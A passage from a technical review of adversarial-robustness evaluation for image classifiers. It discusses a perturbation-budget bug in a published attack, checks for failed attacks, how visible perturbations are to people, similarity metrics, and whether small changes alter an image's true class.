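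| Round | Largest change allowed by the faulty code | Largest change measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| 2 | 16/255 | 15.8/255 |
| 3 | 24/255 | 23.6/255 |
| 4 | 32/255 | 30.5/255 |
| 20 | 160/255 | – |

The attack ran for 20 rounds by default, so it could change a value by up to 160 levels, more than enough to turn any image grey. One of the images in Fort's note had changed by about 83 levels. Fort found the fault in December 2024 while trying to reproduce the attack with code that tracked the size of the perturbation. Zhang agreed by email, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly called it an "unfortunate mistake".

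In the corrected paper, the attack stays within 8/255 and reduces accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues now also save the attacked images and check them with a separate script, which doesn't share any mistakes in the attack code.

The correction raised the CIFAR-10 figure by about 7 points and the CIFAR-100 figure by about 14. The main conclusion still holds, because a valid attack still removes most of the accuracy that AutoAttack had left.

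#### What each side still claims

Zhang and colleagues maintain that the defence isn't robust, while Fort maintains that it keeps a meaningful amount of robustness. He reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under his own adaptive attack at 8/255, but gives no figure for CIFAR-10. He adds that people sometimes make the same mistakes as the model on the attacked images.

The two sides tested different models, so their results of 14% and more than 20% can both be correct. Zhang and colleagues used networks trained from the public demonstration code, on both datasets. Fort used a stronger version that draws on all 54 layers listed for its ResNet-152 network, on CIFAR-100 only.

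The gap would be hard to interpret even if both figures came from the same model. With 100 test images, the 14% figure has a sampling error of about ±7 points. Fort's note doesn't give the number of images or the full settings of his attack, and both figures are upper bounds that a better attack could lower. At most, the evidence supports some remaining robustness, well below the 48% first reported for CIFAR-100. Running the corrected attack on Fort's stronger model, with the full test set and saved images, could narrow the disagreement.

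### Which check catches which error

Measuring the largest change in the saved images shows whether an attack exceeded its perturbation budget, and would have revealed the error in the first attack paper before publication.

No accuracy curve can replace that measurement. Suppose a fault multiplies every budget by a constant c. The measured curve is then:

measured accuracy(ε) = accuracy at a real budget of c × ε

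This curve starts at the clean accuracy, because c × 0 is 0, then never rises and eventually reaches zero. If all 20 rounds use their full allowance, c is 20, and the accuracy that belongs at 8/255 appears at 0.4/255. The curve falls very steeply, but so does the curve of any undefended network, so the steepness does not reveal the error. A misread image range is hard to detect for the same reason.

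Failed attacks have several causes, and the best check depends on the cause.

| Fault | Check that catches it | Does the curve show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero gradients | Attack with no limit on ε | Yes, accuracy stays above zero |
| Too few steps | Double the steps | Not reliably |
| Discarded successes | Keep the best image from every run | Not reliably |
| Randomness that confuses the attack | Fix the random choices, then average over them | Not reliably |
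| A component that masks gradients | Attack a copy without it and transfer the images | Only if the attack also fails at large ε |

The last fault is the hardest to see. An attack can reduce accuracy to zero with unlimited ε and still miss most of the adversarial examples within 8/255, as probably happened with "Ensemble everything everywhere". The resulting accuracy curve would look like that of a moderately robust network.

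The most useful single check on a defence with an unusual component is a transfer attack from a copy without that component. This attack lowered the accuracy of Boytsov and colleagues' random ensemble from 90.8% to 18.2%, and it was the most effective valid stage against CrossMax on CIFAR-10. A plain adversarially trained network has no such component, so the most useful single check is to extend the curve until accuracy reaches zero.

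## What looking at the images can and cannot show

Attack papers usually print a row of attacked images and call the changes imperceptible, a word that covers several different claims. Looking at the images can reveal some coding errors that don't show up in an accuracy curve, but it can't show how strong an attack is.

### Four meanings of "imperceptible"

Calling an adversarial change "imperceptible" can mean that people can't detect it at all, that they don't notice it unless the original is beside it, that the image doesn't look suspicious, or that the image still shows the same class. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, drew similar distinctions by asking what real attackers need. Someone who streams a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter can visibly distort the picture, as long as viewers can still enjoy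 the fight. Someone who plays a hidden command to a voice assistant needs a recording that sounds innocent. Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real system that an attacker could fool only with an undetectable change, and found no convincing example.

Each claim needs its own experiment.

| Claim | Experiment | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| People can't detect the change | Show pairs side by side or in quick alternation, with no time limit, and ask "same or different?" | Viewers answer "different" no more often for attacked pairs than for identical ones |
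| People don't notice it without the original | Show single images and ask whether someone has altered each one | Viewers call attacked and clean images altered equally often |
| The image doesn't look suspicious | Give people an ordinary task, such as sorting photographs, without mentioning attacks | They report attacked images as odd no more often than clean ones |
| The class is unchanged | Ask what each image shows, with no time limit | Viewers name the original class as often as they do for clean images |

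If people can't tell an attacked image from its original, the image won't look suspicious or seem to show a different class. The reverse doesn't hold, since a truck with one bright green pixel is still clearly a truck even though people can see the change.

All of these experiments need clean images as a control, because a viewer who answers "altered" every time catches every attack without detecting anything. They also need many trials. Someone guessing gets 59 or more answers right out of 100 only about 4% of the time, so that score suggests a real ability. But a viewer who can pick out the attacked image 55% of the time would usually score below 59, so 100 trials would usually miss that ability. Gilmer and colleagues add that the result depends on how long people look and how motivated they are to find a difference.

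*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) tested the claim about class on MNIST. It asked 349 people recruited online whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. In one part, 203 participants recognised 96% of 5,355 samples as digits and classified 95% correctly.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports a more careful experiment, in which people saw each image only briefly. Viewers may make more mistakes on attacked images just because the noise makes the pictures worse, so the experiment included trials in which neither permitted answer was right, such as an airplane altered towards "dog" when the choices were cat and dog. If viewers choose "dog" more often for these images than for airplanes altered towards "cat", poor image quality can't explain the difference.

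### From 32 × 32 pixels to a picture on a screen

On a monitor with pixels a quarter of a millimetre wide, a CIFAR-10 image at its original size is only 8 mm across. From 60 cm away, the finest pattern it can hold has about 21 light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle, which is hard to see at low contrast. Enlarging the image to eight times its original width reduces this to 2.6 cycles per degree, close to where the eye is most sensitive. Enlargement can therefore make almost invisible noise obvious.

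The method of enlargement also affects how visible the changes are. Pixel repetition turns each pixel into a square block of one colour, which preserves every change exactly but adds hard edges that were not visible at the original size. Smooth enlargement fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring pixels, so independent changes partly cancel. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) size of noise that randomly moves every value up or down by 8 levels.

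| What the program does | Typical size of the noise afterwards |
|---|---|
| Enlarges by pixel repetition | 8 levels |
| Enlarges smoothly (bilinear interpolation) | about 5.3 levels |
| Shrinks to half size by averaging | 4 levels |
| Stretches the contrast of a greyscale image that spans 60 levels | 34 levels |
| Stretches the perturbation alone to fill 0 to 255 | about 127 levels |

Many plotting programs automatically stretch greyscale data so that the lowest value becomes black and the highest white. This makes a perturbation of 1 level look as strong as one of 8 levels. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues, 2020) prints a perturbation at maximised contrast and labels it as such. The pattern is then easy to study, but readers can't judge its size from the picture. Multiplying every perturbation by the same stated factor preserves their relative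 sizes, provided that all the results stay within the display range.

Rounding to 8 bits matters only for much smaller changes, so Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) left budgets below one level out of their viewing test in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*.

JPEG compression removes much more. It divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. At quality 60, the standard steps for brightness run from 8 for some coarse patterns to 97 for some fine ones. Independent noise of 8 levels in each colour typically changes a pattern's strength by about 5, so in smooth areas most of it rounds to zero. JPEG also adds ripples that a reader may mistake for the attack.

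JPEG compression can change the classifier's prediction. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2018) shows two attacked versions of one image. A network classified each as a ship with 60% probability. After JPEG compression at quality 60, it still classified one as a ship, with 50% probability, but classified the other as a dog, with 52%. A JPEG figure may therefore show an image that no longer produces the prediction printed below it.

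### Brightness, colour and texture

Even on the same screen, a change of 8 levels is easier to see in some parts of an image than in others. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, use a formula for the smallest noticeable change in brightness, where I is the brightest level among a pixel and its eight neighbours:

threshold = 17 × (1 − √(I/127)) + 3, if I is at most 127

threshold = 3 × (I − 127)/128 + 3, if I is above 127

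The threshold is 20 levels in black areas, 3 in mid-grey and 6 in white. By this formula, a change of 8 levels is noticeable wherever I is at least 64. A change of 4 levels is noticeable only when I is between 113 and 169, and a change of 2 levels is never noticeable. The thresholds are approximate because they don't account for how much the image is enlarged.

An attack changes red, green and blue separately, and the eye is most sensitive to green. With the usual brightness weights of 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue, raising all three colours by 8 levels raises brightness by 8. Lowering green by 8 levels while raising red and blue by 8 changes brightness by only 1.4 levels, although the ℓ∞ size is the same.

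Texture also hides noise. To estimate how noticeable a change is, Luo and colleagues divide it by the standard deviation of the surrounding 3 × 3 pixels. A change of 8 levels scores 4 in a smooth sky with a standard deviation of 2, but only 0.2 in foliage with a standard deviation of 40. An author can therefore make an attack look less noticeable by showing a frog among leaves instead of an airplane against the sky.

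### Similar noise, different accuracy

Papers often describe the size of a perturbation by its peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, measured in decibels (dB). Higher values mean smaller changes:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared change, in levels. If every value moves by exactly 8 levels, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is 30.1 dB, whether the signs come from FGSM or a random number generator. PGD gives a slightly higher PSNR because it changes some values by less than the limit.

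*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) tested CIFAR-10 networks on random noise (100 samples per image) and on PGD, both within 8/255, and found that the two had very different effects on accuracy.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under random noise | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% |
| Designed to resist nearly all random perturbations | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% |
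| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% |

Random noise reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by 3 points, while PGD reduced it by 93. The network trained to resist random perturbations lost almost no accuracy to noise, but PGD defeated it. An evaluator who tested that network only on noisy images would think it was extremely robust.

This noise was milder than random signs because its values were spread evenly between −8 and +8 levels, giving a PSNR of 34.8 dB. Random signs at 8 levels have a root-mean-square size about 1.7 times as large, so they would probably lower the ordinary network's accuracy by more than 3 points, but by far less than PGD does. The effects of random changes mostly cancel, as expected from Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument.

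Two real attacks can also have the same PSNR but different strengths. In *Multiple Perturbation Attack*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022) attacked a defended CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Successful images from PGD and AutoAttack both had a PSNR of 40.89 dB, but the network's accuracy was 74.9% under PGD and 68.8% under AutoAttack. The PSNR values match because PSNR depends only on the perturbation's ℓ2 length, and both attacks used their whole budget.

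A strong attack can also be too small to see. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports AutoAttack results for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 91.67% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 39.15% at 1/255, 6.46% at 2/255 and zero at 8/255. By the brightness formula, nobody should notice a change of 2 levels. Visible noise in a paper's figure may only mean that the attack used a large budget because the network was hard to fool.

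### Speckle and structure

Perturbations made against ordinary networks usually look like coloured speckle, while those made against adversarially trained networks often follow the outlines of objects. A classifier that uses a weighted sum of pixel values shows why this might happen. An ℓ∞ attack can lower the correct class's score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so every nonzero weight lets the attack lower the score further. A small weight on an isolated pixel may help slightly on clean images, but the attack can use it to lower the score by more than it adds. Adversarial training therefore tends to remove such weights and keep those that respond to strong evidence, such as edges and large areas of colour.

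Ordinary training has no such penalty, so the gradient contains many weak, irregular dependencies on single pixels. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's signs, so they change these pixels by the same step as those on an important edge, which produces speckle. The argument is exact only for the weighted sum, but it fits what researchers see in deep networks. For example, Redgrave and Czajka made their maps of important pixels with an adversarially trained network because earlier work had found such maps easier to interpret.

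Speckle can also contain a hidden shape. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) combined perturbations computed on several networks and on noisy copies of an image, which reduces the parts that differ between networks. On CIFAR-10, the combined perturbations for a car and a bird resembled the objects' shapes, and the one for a dog showed mainly its face. The paper reports that recognisable features appeared consistently across the 200 images in its experiment.

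The structure of a perturbation affects how visible it is after the image is processed. Smooth enlargement weakens independent speckle by about a third but barely changes a patch of pixels whose values all shifted in the same direction. At the same ε, an attack on an adversarially trained network may therefore look stronger in a figure than an attack on an ordinary one, although it fools the network less often.

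### What viewers noticed

Four studies measured what people see, each with a different task.

| Study | Viewers | Images | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | 330 | Single photographs of birds, 224 × 224 pixels | Say whether each of 50 images is altered |
| Shah and colleagues | 36 | 31 side-by-side pairs from research on human poses | Grade the difference from 1 to 3 |
| Göpfert and colleagues | 35 | 240 side-by-side ImageNet pairs, shown for 5 seconds each | Answer "identical" or "different" |
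| Liu and colleagues | 60 | CIFAR-10 images, with 150 attacked versions per attack | Score the difference from 0 to 10 within 5 seconds |

Redgrave and Czajka's participants first saw a clean image paired with one attacked at 8/255, and another clean image paired with one attacked at 1/255. They then judged ten pictures, each shown clean and attacked at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. They almost always missed the smallest changes, but spotted most attacked images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

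These results come from people who knew what to look for. Participants also saw the same bird several times, so they could compare versions from memory. Four out of every five images were attacked, so a person who always answered "altered" would have been right 80% of the time. The low detection rates at small budgets show that participants didn't do this, but the 80% detection rate at 8/255 still has to be compared with the rate for clean images, which the paper plots in the same chart.

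Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful, and that smaller attacks are more dangerous. This makes sense where an operator checks the images, but many systems classify images that nobody looks at.

In Shah and colleagues' test, grade 1 meant the difference was imperceptible, grade 2 meant it was perceptible but not annoying, and grade 3 meant it was annoying. They published the mean grade and an estimated chance that a viewer perceives the change. The last column gives the possible share of ratings above 1 for each mean grade.

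| ε in levels | Mean grade | Published estimate | Share that the mean allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.0% | 7–14% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.1% | 8–15% |
| 4 | 1.44 | 17.3% | 22–44% |
| 8 | 1.96 | 47.9% | 48–96% |
| 16 | 2.54 | 77.9% | 77–100% |
| 32 | 2.86 | 97.8% | 93–100% |

If the mean rating is 1.44, for example, the share of ratings above 1 must be between 22% (if all of those are 3) and 44% (if all are 2). The published estimate of 17.3% is below this range because Shah and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the ratings, which suits a three-point scale badly. Their estimates for small budgets are therefore too low. The table has no row for identical pairs, so some of the differences that viewers reported at 1 or 2 levels may be false alarms.

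Göpfert and colleagues showed viewers pairs of images, including identical pairs, which viewers almost always recognised. The other pairs matched an original with an image altered by either BIM, the forerunner of PGD, or a modified version that places its changes in busy parts of the image. Viewers called fewer than half of the BIM pairs identical, but more than half of the pairs from the modified attack. Göpfert and colleagues conclude that people don't perceive the modified attack's images as different from the originals, but viewers called these pairs identical significantly less often than truly identical ones. Both attacks ran until the network was 99% certain of the wrong class, so the results don't correspond to any single ε.

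Only Liu and colleagues used CIFAR-10, and they tested three attacks that change a few pixels each. Their own attack, GreedyFool, got the lowest (least noticeable) average score in every class, while an attack limited to a single pixel got the highest in most classes. The changes to these pixels were often large. In one set of ten GreedyFool images, each had one or two altered pixels, and the largest change in each image ranged from 2 to 247 levels. The scores therefore can't be used to estimate how noticeable noise of 8 levels would be when spread over the whole image.

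#### How far the results apply to CIFAR-10

In larger photographs, people miss most changes of 1 or 2 levels but often see changes of 8 levels. This general trend should hold for CIFAR-10, but the percentages probably won't. Viewers normally see CIFAR-10 images enlarged, which makes the noise coarser and easier to spot beside the original. Without the original, the noise may be harder to recognise, because an enlarged 32 × 32 photograph already looks blocky or blurred and few people know what a clean one should look like.

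These effects work in opposite directions, so we can't simply adjust a detection rate for bird photographs up or down to estimate one for CIFAR-10. A direct test would present people with CIFAR-10 images at perturbation budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixel levels, once in pairs and once alone, with a fixed enlargement and viewing distance. Repeating the test with random-sign noise at the same budgets would show whether people notice the attack's pattern or only its size.

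### Similarity measures on small images

Some papers replace viewers with a formula. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares two images x and y in small overlapping windows:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the mean level in a window, σ² the variance and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two images. For levels from 0 to 255, the constants C₁ and C₂ are usually 6.5 and 58.5. Identical windows score 1.

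Unlike PSNR, SSIM takes texture into account. For random noise of 8 levels in one colour channel, a perfectly flat window scores about 0.48, while a window with a standard deviation of 40 scores 0.98. But the common 11 × 11 window covers 12% of a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.2% of a 224 × 224 image, so SSIM is a much less local measure on CIFAR-10. Only 47% of CIFAR-10 pixels can be the centre of a complete window, so how an implementation handles the border can noticeably change the average score.

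LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the internal signals that two images produce in a trained network, weighting the differences to fit human judgements. Lower scores mean more similar images. The common version uses AlexNet, a network built for much larger images. A 32 × 32 input shrinks to a grid of 7 × 7 positions after the first layer, 3 × 3 after the second, and a single position in the last three, so the output of most layers doesn't show where in the image a change occurred. Enlarging the images first avoids this but gives a different score, so a paper should state the input size.

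Tran and colleagues measured successful attacks on one defended CIFAR-10 network, with budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1.

| AutoAttack version | PSNR (higher is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 30.75 dB | 0.954 | 0.0079 |
| ℓ2 | 40.89 dB | 0.995 | 0.0013 |
| ℓ1 | 30.98 dB | 0.958 | 0.0117 |

By PSNR and SSIM, the ℓ1 images are slightly closer to the originals than the ℓ∞ images. Yet Tran and colleagues describe the ℓ1 changes as obvious to the naked eye, with strangely coloured pixels scattered across the picture. In one image, the attack had also faded out a horse's back legs. By LPIPS, the ℓ1 images are the most different from the originals, which is consistent with that description, but the gap between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ was much smaller on a second network (0.0096 against 0.0085).

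The description comes from the researchers' own inspection, not a viewing test. Each row averages only the images on which the attack succeeded, so the rows cover different images. Even so, two sets of CIFAR-10 images can have nearly equal PSNR and SSIM and look clearly different. These measures are useful for comparing similar kinds of noise under fixed settings, but none of them has a known value at which people stop noticing changes to a 32 × 32 image.

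### Errors that a picture reveals

Looking at a few images is still worthwhile, because some coding errors produce unmistakable pictures.

| What the image looks like | Likely error |
|---|---|
| Nine small, almost grey copies of the object | The program mixed up the order of the stored values (CIFAR-10 files hold all the red values, then green, then blue) |
| Blue skies turned orange | Red and blue are swapped |
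| Large areas of solid black and harsh colours | The display expected values from 0 to 1 but received normalised ones |
| Black specks in bright areas | The program didn't clip before saving in 8 bits, so 258 became 2 |
| Heavy noise over the whole image | ε is far too large for the image range |

When the user in the CleverHans mailing-list thread reported badly degraded images at ε = 0.2, Goodfellow replied with two reference pictures perturbed by random signs, one at ε = 0.2 and one at 8/255. Such pictures are easy to make for any dataset without a network, because random signs look much like an ordinary attack at the same ε. In the dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere", a quick look at the images would also have revealed that the perturbation had exceeded its limit, reaching about 83 levels.

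Smaller errors are harder to see. Few people could tell by eye whether a single image has changes of 6 or 8 levels, and even an attack at half the intended budget looks plausible. An attack that fails because of gradient masking may still move most values to the limit, so its images can look like those of a successful attack. Measuring the largest change to any pixel value gives the size of the perturbation, but only the classifier's predictions on those images show whether the attack worked.

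### Presenting example images fairly

What a figure can show depends most on how its images were chosen. Luo and colleagues base their claim that their attack is the least visible on CIFAR-10 on a figure with four images from that dataset. Tran and colleagues state that some of their examples are the first three test images on which every attack succeeded. This rule prevents them from picking flattering images, but it excludes any image on which an attack failed. Taking the first test image of each class, whatever the outcome, would show both successes and failures.

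Each row of the figure should show the original image, the attacked image and the perturbation, all enlarged by the same whole-number factor by repeating pixels. The figure should use a fixed display range of 0 to 255 and be saved as PNG, which is lossless, instead of JPEG. The perturbation panel can show each change multiplied by 10 and added to mid-grey (128), so that −8 becomes 48 and +8 becomes 208. Using the same multiplier in every perturbation panel lets readers compare the perturbations' sizes as well as their patterns.

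The caption should give the norm, ε, the image range, the largest measured change and the factor used to scale the perturbation for display. The predictions printed with the images should come from the saved files. A fourth panel showing random-sign noise at the same ε, with the network's prediction, lets readers see how little the noise's appearance has to do with its effect. Publishing the attacked images at their original 32 × 32 size also lets readers repeat the measurements and choose their own enlargement.

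## When the change alters what the picture shows

An attacker who turned a horse into a convincing dog would not have fooled a classifier that answered "dog". Benchmarks would still count that answer as an error, because they score every attacked image against its original label. The case for doing so on CIFAR-10 has three steps:

1. No change within 8/255 alters the true class of an image.
2. The original label therefore stays correct, and any other answer is an error.
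3. A perfect classifier would make no such errors, so the right target for robust accuracy is 100%.

The later steps depend on the first, and on the test labels being correct. Croce and colleagues state the first step explicitly. RobustBench takes its budgets from earlier papers, which chose them so that the true label "should stay the same". *RobustBlack* (2024) makes the same assumption, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still relies on it.

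If the assumption fails for some images, the benchmark can be wrong in two ways.

| What people see in the attacked image | Network's answer | Benchmark's verdict | Verdict by what people see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original class | Original class | Correct | Correct |
| Original class | Another class | Error | Error |
| New class | That new class | Error | Correct |
| New class | Original class | Correct | Error |

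The last column uses human judgement as the standard. The true class could instead be defined as whatever stood in front of the camera. The first step would then hold by definition, and 100% would be possible in principle, because CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes are much further apart than 8/255. But a network would then have to label a picture "horse" even when everyone sees a dog in it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* uses the original label as a working assumption, but notes that it is hard to define the real class of an image that no longer shows a real object.

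### The images that beat the best network

Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption using the 2,629 test images that their own network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the clean versions. They worked in batches of 100, at home or in their offices, over several days.

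An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. Otherwise it was invalid. Suppose the original label is "cat" and the raters answer dog, dog, frog and cat. The image is valid if a person answered "cat" with high confidence, and invalid if that person had low confidence or the answer came from GPT-4.

By this rule, 727 images were invalid, which is 27.7% of the images that beat the network and 7.3% of the whole test set. Bartoldson and colleagues call 39% of the 727 deceptive, because the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. In one example, a horse had come to look like a dog. The rest of the 727 are ambiguous and show no clear object.

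On average, the three people gave the original label for about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images, or 64%. To estimate human accuracy on the full test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also be right on all 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

GPT-4 gave the original label for 1,160 of the 2,629, which gives 85.31% on the same assumption. The assumption is generous because nobody looked at the 7,371 images, and people sometimes misread even clean CIFAR-10 photographs. For these raters and this attack, 90.46% is therefore closer to an upper limit than a best guess.

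Dropping the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% without changing any of its answers:

7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%

The human estimate rises to 96.46%. The two human figures imply that the average person gave the original label for about 101 of the 727 invalid images, or 14%. This is not far above the 10% expected from guessing, but it is low partly because the rule excludes every image that two raters got right.

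The 90.46% also nearly matches a forecast. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas to their training runs to predict the loss of larger networks trained on more data. With unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images, one formula levels off at a loss of 0.48, which they convert to an accuracy of about 90%. They take the match as support for a limit caused by invalid images. But another of their formulas levels off at 0.52, which converts to about 87%. The forecast is consistent with the human study but too imprecise to confirm it.

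### How far to trust the count

Three raters are very few, and these three belonged to the team looking to explain the limit. The web page also showed them their running scores, so they could have learned from their mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of raters and have put some of the images in an online quiz. However, every rater did at least 21 points worse on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so the effect doesn't come from one careless person.

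The count also depends on the rule. The rule is lenient towards the benchmark, since one confident person can make an image valid. But it groups deceptive images, which clearly show a new class, with images that show nothing clearly. Dropping only the roughly 284 deceptive images would raise the network's score to about 75.9%, a much smaller correction than dropping both groups.

Some of the 2,629 images were probably hard to recognise even before the attack, since the network got 632 of the clean versions wrong. People were about 25 points more accurate on the clean versions than on the attacked ones, or about 89% accurate. The average person made roughly 954 errors on the attacked images, so about 300 of those would have occurred anyway and the attack added about 650.

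The attack's real effect may be larger than that. Standard AutoAttack skips images the network already misclassifies. If the team used it, the "attacked" versions of those 632 images were identical to the clean ones, and the whole drop came from the other 1,997 images, where it would be about 33 points. However, the raters always saw the attacked version before the clean one, and the second look may have improved their accuracy on the clean images, which would exaggerate the drop.

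The clean comparison shows that the attack made images harder for people to recognise, but it doesn't correct the figure of 727. The rule doesn't depend on whether anyone recognised the clean version, so a photograph that was unrecognisable from the start can count as invalid. A better rule would require most raters to recognise the clean version and fail to recognise the attacked one.

The selection of images limits how far the count applies to other networks. AutoAttack builds its changes from the network under test, and another network would fail on different photographs and lead to different changes. The 7,371 surviving images may not all be valid either. If 200 of them had also lost their original class, removing those too would lower the revised score from 79.5% to 79.0%.

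AutoAttack is designed to fool the network rather than people, so 90.46% is a poor measure of human robustness. But this strengthens the case against the benchmark's first step, because an attack designed to mislead people might find class-changing perturbations within 8/255 for many more images.

No study appears to have repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with independent raters. In the closest later work, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used larger images. They took four robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers assigned to different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each picture.

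Each classifier agreed with people about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%) on the pictures made so that it and another classifier would disagree. The design guarantees an average of 50%, because whichever class a person chooses, exactly one of the two classifiers agrees. In a fairer test, 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

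These pictures are not small changes to photographs, so they can't be used to confirm or refute the 727. But they show that robust networks and people often divide images into classes differently. An evaluator has to ask people about each image, because one that fools a robust network may not fool a person.

### People misled by small changes

Redgrave and Czajka asked viewers only whether someone had altered an image. Three other experiments tested whether perturbations change what people think an image shows.

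| Experiment | Networks used for the attack | Largest change | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* | ten ordinary networks | 32 levels | about 63 milliseconds | more mistakes |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | ordinary networks | 2 to 16 levels | unlimited | a slight bias in choosing between two images |
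| Gaziv and colleagues | robust networks | ℓ2 length of 30 | 200 milliseconds | about 90% no longer named the original class |

In the first experiment, 38 people chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Of the 35 who saw pets, 29 were less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, so that it stayed the same size but no longer matched the picture. Of the same 35 people, 22 were less accurate with the attack than with the flipped version. People with unlimited time generally still saw the original class, so the errors came from haste and the images remained valid.

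In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used smaller changes. They showed people two versions of one photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if neither looked like one. Each of three such experiments had between 389 and 396 participants, who on average picked the version predicted by the networks about 3 to 7 percentage points above chance. This shows that people are sensitive to the perturbations, but a slight preference between two pictures of a bottle doesn't mean that either picture shows a cat.

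Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects. People chose among nine animal categories. When the perturbation came from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When such a perturbation targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same length from an ordinary network had very little effect. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste is a less likely explanation here.

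Their budget was larger than the CIFAR-10 limit of 8 levels. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, an ℓ2 length of 30 changes each value by about 20 levels, so the 90% can't be assumed to hold at 8/255. The contrast between the two kinds of network is more useful, because it fits what Bartoldson and colleagues found with a very robust network. It suggests that invalid images make up a larger share of a network's errors as networks improve. An undefended network has almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, and nearly all its errors are real mistakes.

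#### Two images in a lecture hall

Fort, whose defence was at the centre of the "Ensemble everything everywhere" dispute, reports that in November 2024 he showed a lecture audience at EPFL two attacked images, each perturbed by at most 8/255. His model had classified a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, both CIFAR-100 classes. Given a short list of classes, the audience overwhelmingly chose the same wrong answers as the model. He argues that benchmarks should not count such cases as successful attacks.

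Two chosen images can show only that this sometimes happens. Even if Fort had drawn them at random from all his successful attacks, two out of two would be compatible with a true rate as low as 22%. He says that his attacks affected people in similar ways "not infrequently", but doesn't report how many did, how many people viewed the images, or what they answered for the clean versions.

The short list of classes can also skew people's answers. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports experiments on why people sometimes agree with a network's wrong label. Agreement depended on the researchers' choice of images and answer options, and participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When the researchers controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance. People may well label a grey-blue picture "mountain" if the list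 offers nothing closer. Bartoldson and colleagues avoided part of this problem by always offering all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) includes example images from a corrected attack on the same defence. Some perturbations had a recognisable meaning, such as one that made a cat look like a dog, but others didn't. This is compatible with Fort's observation, since a defence can fail in human-like ways on some images and in senseless ways on many more.

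### When the network should have changed its answer

Invalid images can also make a network look better than it is. If a change turns a 3 into a 5 and the network still outputs "3", the benchmark counts the output as correct. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls such an image an invariance-based adversarial example, because the network's output stays the same when the correct label changes.

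They produced such images from MNIST digits. For each digit, a program looked for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the ℓ∞ budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with an equal number of clean digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit.

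| Images | Share that became a new digit |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0% |
| Program, ε = 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ε = 0.3 | 26% |
| Program, ε = 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ε = 0.4 | 88% |

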